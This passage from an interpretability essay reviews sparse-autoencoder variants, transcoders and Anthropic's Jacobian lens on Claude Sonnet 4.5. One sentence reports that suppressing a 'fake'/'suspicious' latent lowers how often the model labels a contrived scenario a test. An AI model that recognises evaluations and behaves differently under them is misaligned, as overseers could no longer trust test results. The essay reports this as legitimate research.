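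Since end-to-end training minimizes the change in the output, a small increase in loss when the SAE is spliced in is not independent evidence that the features are right. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition should explain the model's performance anyway. Interpretability is a more independent check. The version trained on later layers was as interpretable as standard SAEs with similar sparsity, and more interpretable than those with a similar loss increase in two of the three layers tested.

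The reconstructions are poor. The version trained only on the output shrinks activations to about a third of their length, though this does limited damage because normalization restores their size before the next module. It also reproduces later-layer activations badly, and its latents differ a lot between random seeds. Adding the later layers to the loss makes the latents much more reproducible and brings the error in those layers close to that of a standard SAE.

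#### A direction that the output ignores

In layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a real case of the fault that the Apollo essay describes. A cluster of latents whose directions point partly away from the first principal component contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on the output and later layers. This component mainly carries the massive activation at the first token. The second SAE reproduced the component with a correlation of 0.996 at the first token but only 0.26 at other tokens.

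Replacing the component's value at every token after the first with a value from another text produced a KL divergence from the original output of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components. The standard SAE had used hundreds of latents partly to reproduce variation that barely affects the output.

#### The two examples again

End-to-end training solves the example with ten neurons. The output depends only on the reconstruction's component along the output weights. A latent pointing in another direction would need a larger value to produce the same component, so the L1 penalty favours a latent along the output weights.

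End-to-end training cannot separate properties that the model uses independently. In the coloured shapes example, if later layers use both colour and shape, both dictionaries reproduce the activation exactly and give a KL divergence of zero, so the combined one still has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller. If the output depends only on colour, however, latents for red and blue are enough and the penalty falls to 1, so end-to-end training can remove distinctions that the model does not use.

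Some of the latents fit this account. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "posted by", while the SAE trained on the output and later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. But adding the later layers to the loss can make the SAE encode unused information again. For example, information about an object's shape may stay in the residual stream long after any layer uses it, and the SAE then has to reconstruct it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra loss term may lead the SAE to learn less important features.

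The method uses gradients to adjust the SAE, but its loss depends on the actual output after a replacement, so it mostly avoids the errors of a linear estimate. If an SAE lost direction D from the four-direction example, the output would be badly wrong. However, the SAE could still reduce its L1 penalty by halving D from 1 to 0.5, which would hardly affect the output because $2\tanh(5D)$ saturates, falling only from 2.00 to 1.97.

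### Gradient sparse autoencoders

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep reconstruction error as the training loss and change only the choice of active latents. Instead of the $k$ latents with the largest values $z_i$, as in TopK, a gradient SAE keeps those with the largest scores

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, |d_i \cdot g|,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the gradient counts. The product $z_i |d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. Only the selected latents receive updates, so training gradually shifts the dictionary towards directions to which the loss is sensitive.

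This approach was motivated by an experiment that added random changes to GPT-2's activations. The size of a change poorly predicted its effect on the loss, which varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the change's direction. The gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

Most of the tests used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 14 million tokens of training data. For a given number of active latents, gradient SAEs had similar reconstruction error to TopK SAEs, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions increased its loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Human raters found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable.

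The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activation and measured how much the probability rose for the tokens the direction points towards. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK, mainly because fewer latents had no effect. The steering was not very precise, though. In an example with a latent for artificial intelligence, tokens outside the target list gained 0.73 in total probability with the gradient SAE, compared with 0.90 with TopK.

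Selecting by gradient inherits the problem of saturation. Take the four-direction example with one latent per direction, each at one standard deviation, and use the gradient of $y$ with $\beta = 10$:

| Direction | TopK score | Gradient SAE score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 21 |
| C | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| D | 1 | 1.02 |

With three active latents, TopK keeps D, but the gradient SAE drops it even though D accounts for almost half of the output variance. Both keep A, which has no effect. Olmo and colleagues recognize the related risk that a model may be insensitive to small changes around a real activation but sensitive to larger ones.

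Using the loss has two further drawbacks. The gradient is small when the model confidently predicts the right token, so selection in those cases reverts to ordinary TopK. The loss also depends on the actual next token, so the latents a gradient SAE selects can depend on text the model has not yet read, which is awkward if they are meant to explain how the model made its prediction.

A gradient SAE only partly solves the problems in the two examples. In the ten-neuron example, it favours latents that have a component along the output weights, but it still has to reconstruct the other directions. In the coloured-shapes example, the combined latents still give the lowest reconstruction error when only one latent can be active. Computing the latents requires a forward and a backward pass through the rest of the model, although Olmo and colleagues found no significant increase in the resources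 needed for training on GPT-2.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A different approach is to make the connections between latents sparse as well as the latents themselves. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$. With $J$ as the Jacobian of the output latents with respect to the input latents, the loss is

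$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But if 32 latents are active on each side, only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries can be nonzero, and a short formula gives them without repeated backward passes:

$$J_{\text{active}} = W_e^{(y)} W_2 \,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\, W_1 W_d^{(x)}.$$

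From right to left, the factors of the Jacobian are the decoder directions of the active input latents, the MLP's first weight matrix, the slopes of its neurons at their current inputs $h$, its second weight matrix, and the encoder directions of the active output latents. Training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian term on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the term adds only about a tenth to the training time of two ordinary SAEs.

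Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With a suitable $\lambda$, far fewer Jacobian entries exceeded a small threshold, while the increase in model loss from splicing in SAE reconstructions grew only slightly and interpretability scores stayed about the same. Larger values of $\lambda$ worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M linked an input latent and an output latent that both activated on fragments like "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t".

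#### Are derivatives good enough here?

Within an MLP, the derivative of an output latent with respect to an input latent predicted the effect of larger changes to the input well. Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an active input latent, whose typical value is 2.5, and compared the resulting change in each active output latent with the change the derivative predicted. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of input-output pairs in Pythia-410M. In a sample from Pythia-70M, 88% of the relations between input and output latents were linear, 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it, and 2% were neither.

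In about 2% of the Pythia-70M pairs, the derivative was near zero but the output changed a lot, typically because subtracting 1 moved the input latent across a threshold. This is the same error as with direction D, but it seems uncommon here. But the test changes one latent at a time, so it could miss effects that appear only when two or more change together. It also leaves out attention, where saturation can be severe.

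#### Sparser or just smaller?

An L1 penalty can also be reduced by making every entry smaller. If all the entries halved, fewer would exceed a fixed threshold, but the pattern of connections would be unchanged. Farnik and colleagues consider this objection and answer it with norms that give different weight to large entries. Take a Jacobian with entries 4, 1, 1 and 1:

| Change | Entries | Sum | Largest entry |
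|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Smaller | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Sparser | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Shrinking all the entries reduces their sum and the largest entry in the same proportion, while making the connections sparser reduces the sum without changing the largest entry. In Pythia-70M, the norms that depend on many entries fell, while those dominated by the largest stayed roughly the same. Most of the effect was therefore greater sparsity, though the entries also shrank slightly.

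This answer is less helpful for another of the paper's findings, that Jacobians are sparser in trained networks than in networks with random weights. The finding matters because ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on both kinds of network, so a measure that distinguishes them might reflect what the network has learned. But the comparison counts Jacobian entries above a threshold, and training could lower that count by weakening the MLP's response. A measure that does not depend on scale would be more convincing.

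#### Fewer connections per token

The Jacobian penalty does not solve the coloured shapes problem either, because it can be lower for combined latents than for separate ones. Suppose the MLP reads only the colour and copies it to its output, where the output SAE has latents for red and blue. On a red square, the separate input latents have derivatives of 1 for "red" and 0 for "square", a total of 1. The combined latent has a derivative of only 0.71, because only part of its direction lies along "red".

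The combined dictionary therefore has a lower penalty, even though it has four connections over all the objects and the separate one has two. The loss adds up derivatives token by token, so it does not count how many different connections are needed across the whole dataset.

The situation in the ten-neuron example hardly arises, because the method decomposes the MLP's input and output but not its hidden layer. An output latent can represent $x^2$ directly. But the derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so the connection strength varies from token to token, and the Jacobian on any one token does not show that the function is a square.

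### Transcoders

Transcoders replace the MLP instead of decomposing the activations on either side of it. As Farnik and colleagues describe them, they are much wider MLPs with a sparse hidden layer, trained to give the same output $f(x)$ as the original for the same input. The usual form is the same as an SAE's, with a different target:

$$T(x) = W_d\,\sigma(W_e x + b_e) + b_d, \qquad \text{minimizing } \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - T(x) \rVert^2$$

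together with a sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents. Each latent stands for a piece of the MLP's computation, with one direction that it reads and another that it writes. A Jacobian SAE shows which input latents affect which output latents, so Farnik and colleagues see no meaningful way yet to compare the two methods numerically.

A transcoder replaces the ten neurons, so nobody has to find the right direction among them. Every latent that contributes to $x^2$ can write along the same output direction. Several latents may be needed to approximate the curve, and one author of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* expects ordinary transcoders to struggle with this but probably succeed.

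The coloured shapes remain a problem because using one latent for red squares is still sparser than using separate latents for red and square. A reader of the essay gave another case that transcoders do not solve. If an MLP only rotates a plane, and its inputs lie on a complicated curve in that plane, a transcoder will learn latents for pieces of the curve even though the MLP treats every point the same way. The response to this comment acknowledged that standard transcoders have this weakness.

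Transcoders do not use derivatives to determine what matters, so they avoid the saturation problem. But they are trained to minimize the squared error in the MLP's output, and this error gives large variations more weight whether or not any later layer uses them.

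## The Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Jacobian lens calculates a dictionary of directions directly from the model's derivatives and its vocabulary, whereas end-to-end autoencoders and transcoders learn theirs through training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each activation, a sparse search selects a few of the directions. These account for little of the variance, but much of the model's multi-step reasoning depends on them.

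### One direction for each token

The lens starts from the Jacobian of the final layer's activations with respect to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A change at position $t$ can affect the final activation there and at every later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs and over 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

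For Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian $J_\ell$ is computed only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. It is then multiplied by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, whose rows are the tokens' unembedding vectors. Row $i$ of $W_U J_\ell$ is the lens direction for token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Its dot product with an activation estimates how strongly that activation pushes the model towards producing the token, now or later, in an average context.

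Ranking the tokens by this value gives a readable list. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The logit lens, an older method, applies $W_U$ directly to the earlier activation, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

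The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians before using them, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. The Local Interaction Basis avoids this by squaring before averaging. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately, to separate a general tendency to say a word from the particular use that one prompt makes of it.

Including later positions also matters. Versions of the lens that consider only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he gives the example of a model reading the name "Michael Jordan". The model looks up "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will need it, so "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but could plausibly appear later.

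### Why the directions need a sparsity limit

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than residual stream dimensions. These directions typically span the whole space, so projecting an activation onto their span would return it unchanged, unlike projecting it onto the smaller subspace defined by the top principal components. Infinitely many combinations of the lens directions would also reproduce the same activation.

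Gurnee and colleagues observed, however, that only a few of the directions are strongly active at once. They define the J-space as the set of sums of at most $k$ lens directions with nonnegative weights, where $k$ is usually 25 or less. Because the weights are nonnegative, the directions can only add to the reconstruction, as an SAE's latents do, so each selected token is one that the activation promotes.

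The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens, so its shape depends on $k$. If the pentagon's five directions were lens directions, the J-space would be five half-lines for $k = 1$ but the entire plane for $k = 2$, because any point lies between two neighbouring directions.

To find an activation's J-space component, Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a solver that adds directions one at a time. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the dictionary is already labelled and a search replaces the encoder. But the dictionary was not trained to fit the activations, and the search can select a token that is only related to the right one. For example, while the model was computing 21 in one arithmetic problem, the solver also selected "26" and "29".

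### Less than a tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The resulting number was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. With that many directions, the J-space explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what a random control explained.

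The control matters because, in a 4,096-dimensional space, even the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would capture roughly 9% of a randomly oriented vector.

Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. With $k = 16$, the J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of these vectors' squared length.

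Massive activations could partly explain the low share of total variance. They are less of a problem for the concept vectors, because the subtraction removes whatever all the prompts have in common. So most of what distinguishes one concept from another also seems to lie outside the J-space.

### Overlap with sparse autoencoder latents

Most SAE latents lie outside the J-space too. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the latents' decoder directions and measured whether each one promoted a few tokens sharply or many tokens weakly. After they excluded latents that simply promote the next token, the share that sharply promoted a few tokens peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

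One latent with a sharp profile promoted "limit" and its equivalents in other languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to output "limit". Latents with diffuse profiles mostly tracked details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. In the later middle layers, J-space latents were active less often but more strongly than average.

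The lens can also correct a misleading description of a latent. The lens directions closest to one latent were for words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". A researcher might have labelled this latent "scientific writing", because it was most active on technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, but the passages included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the latent was suppressed in a contrived test scenario, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28 of 50 without suppression.

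### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Let $V$ have the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" as its columns. The pseudo-inverse $V^{+}$ gives the two amounts, $c = V^{+}h$, and the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this swap changes the answer from 8 to 6.

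On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This counts against the objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

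Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different computations use the same direction. In questions about capitals, languages and continents, they replaced the direction for France with the one for China, then made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but none for numbers. The numbers may be stored outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match their tokens.

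These swaps show that lens directions have an effect, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. The team therefore split independently derived concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

In the first experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the second, it answered two-step questions, and the vector for each intermediate concept was derived from other prompts that implied that concept. The J-space component held about 10–15% of the variance of these vectors. The table shows how often the swapped-in item was among the model's top five outputs in the first experiment, and how often the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in the second.

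| What was swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The two-step result is more informative, since the model never says the intermediate concept. The remainder has most of the variance but changes the answer less than half as often as the J-space component. Even that effect mostly disappears when the concept's J-space coordinates stay at their original values, so the remainder seems to act mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

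### Which abilities survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying the answer.

When applied over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model still wrote fluently. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper.

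The team then tested fourteen tasks. Performance hardly dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given passage. It fell well below the level of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

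Simple recall was unaffected on multiple-choice questions but fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The procedure spared only candidates for the next token, so some of the damage to writing tasks may also have come from removing words that the model would have used a few tokens later.

Swapping one concept at a time shows more clearly which tasks depend on it. With a Spanish passage, the team replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" throughout the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens in both cases, so its presence did not show that the model was using it.

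Whether the length of a line of text appeared in the lens at all depended on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right point, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the passage.

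### Sensitivity can outweigh variance

Multiplying variance by sensitivity gives a rough idea of how such a small share of the variance can matter so much. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as those from random directions.

Suppose the J-space holds 7% of the variance and has ten times the sensitivity of everything else. Its variance times squared sensitivity is $0.07 \times 100 = 7$, compared with 0.93 for the rest, so it accounts for 88% of the total. The real figure could be very different, because an MLP's response to a direction depends on the rest of the activation and the remainder is not random. But the calculation shows how a component that PCA might discard could dominate the next step of a computation.

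The variance outside the J-space is still relevant to the output. The model needs it to continue a passage in Spanish or break a line, and can still do both when the J-space is removed. Which part of the variance is relevant to the output therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

Even multi-step reasoning happens partly outside the J-space. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order, along with "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changes the answer to 70, which is the correct result for (4+17)*3+7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. When the team traced influences between layers, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations that the lens does not capture.

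### Concepts without a token

The standard lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built "template" directions from averages instead of derivatives. They collected activations at points where a word would naturally come next, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The justification is Stein's lemma, which holds for a Gaussian $x$ with mean $\mu$ and a differentiable function $g$:

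$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x - \mu)\big].$$

If $g$ is the probability of saying the word, the left side is close to what the Jacobian lens calculates, and the right side is proportional to the template. Activations are not Gaussian, though, so the two sides can differ a lot. For direction D in the four-direction example, the average gradient is almost zero, while the right side is 2.00. A template could therefore detect a saturated feature that the Jacobian lens misses.

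Templates worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But templates also pick up whatever tends to accompany a word, and they sometimes showed the final answer too early, instead of the intermediate steps.

The tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output, has the same weakness. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda's explanation is that the Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which describes a change too small to set off further processing, while the tuned lens uses a regression, which is trained to predict the results of that processing.

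### Unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gives mostly noise. These layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the output.

One experiment suggests that the network's processing changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and followed the activations through the network. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The experiment doesn't use the lens, so the boundary is probably real, but the result doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could report.

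### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda accepts that the model stores intermediate results in directions that many of its computations share, and that the Jacobian lens finds some of them. He is less sure about the detailed claims and expects many false positives. He also expects errors in the directions to matter more when intervening on activations than when reading them, because changing one along an imperfect direction also adds or removes unrelated content.

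He and two collaborators tried the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 pieces of text. They replicated the tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and found a weak positive effect when they swapped items for the model to name. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model was less capable.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This is what one would expect if the direction for "France" worked mainly because it resembled the direction for "Paris". Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs. He describes the core claims as replicated, but the Qwen results give little independent support for the most important one, that the model reasons through intermediate concepts.

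In an independent test on GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 pieces of text instead of 30 did not change this. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens ranked the token higher at 22 of 23 layers.

This result conflicts with Anthropic's less than it seems to. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. It is better at finding intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. It outperformed the logit lens at this on all six types of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues tried, though only modestly on two. The GPT-2 test did not measure this.

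However, it did look at tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, and the logit lens did better there too. Massive activations may partly explain this, since they can distort an average of Jacobians. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better. GPT-2 may also do too little multi-step reasoning for the lens to detect, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a J-space.
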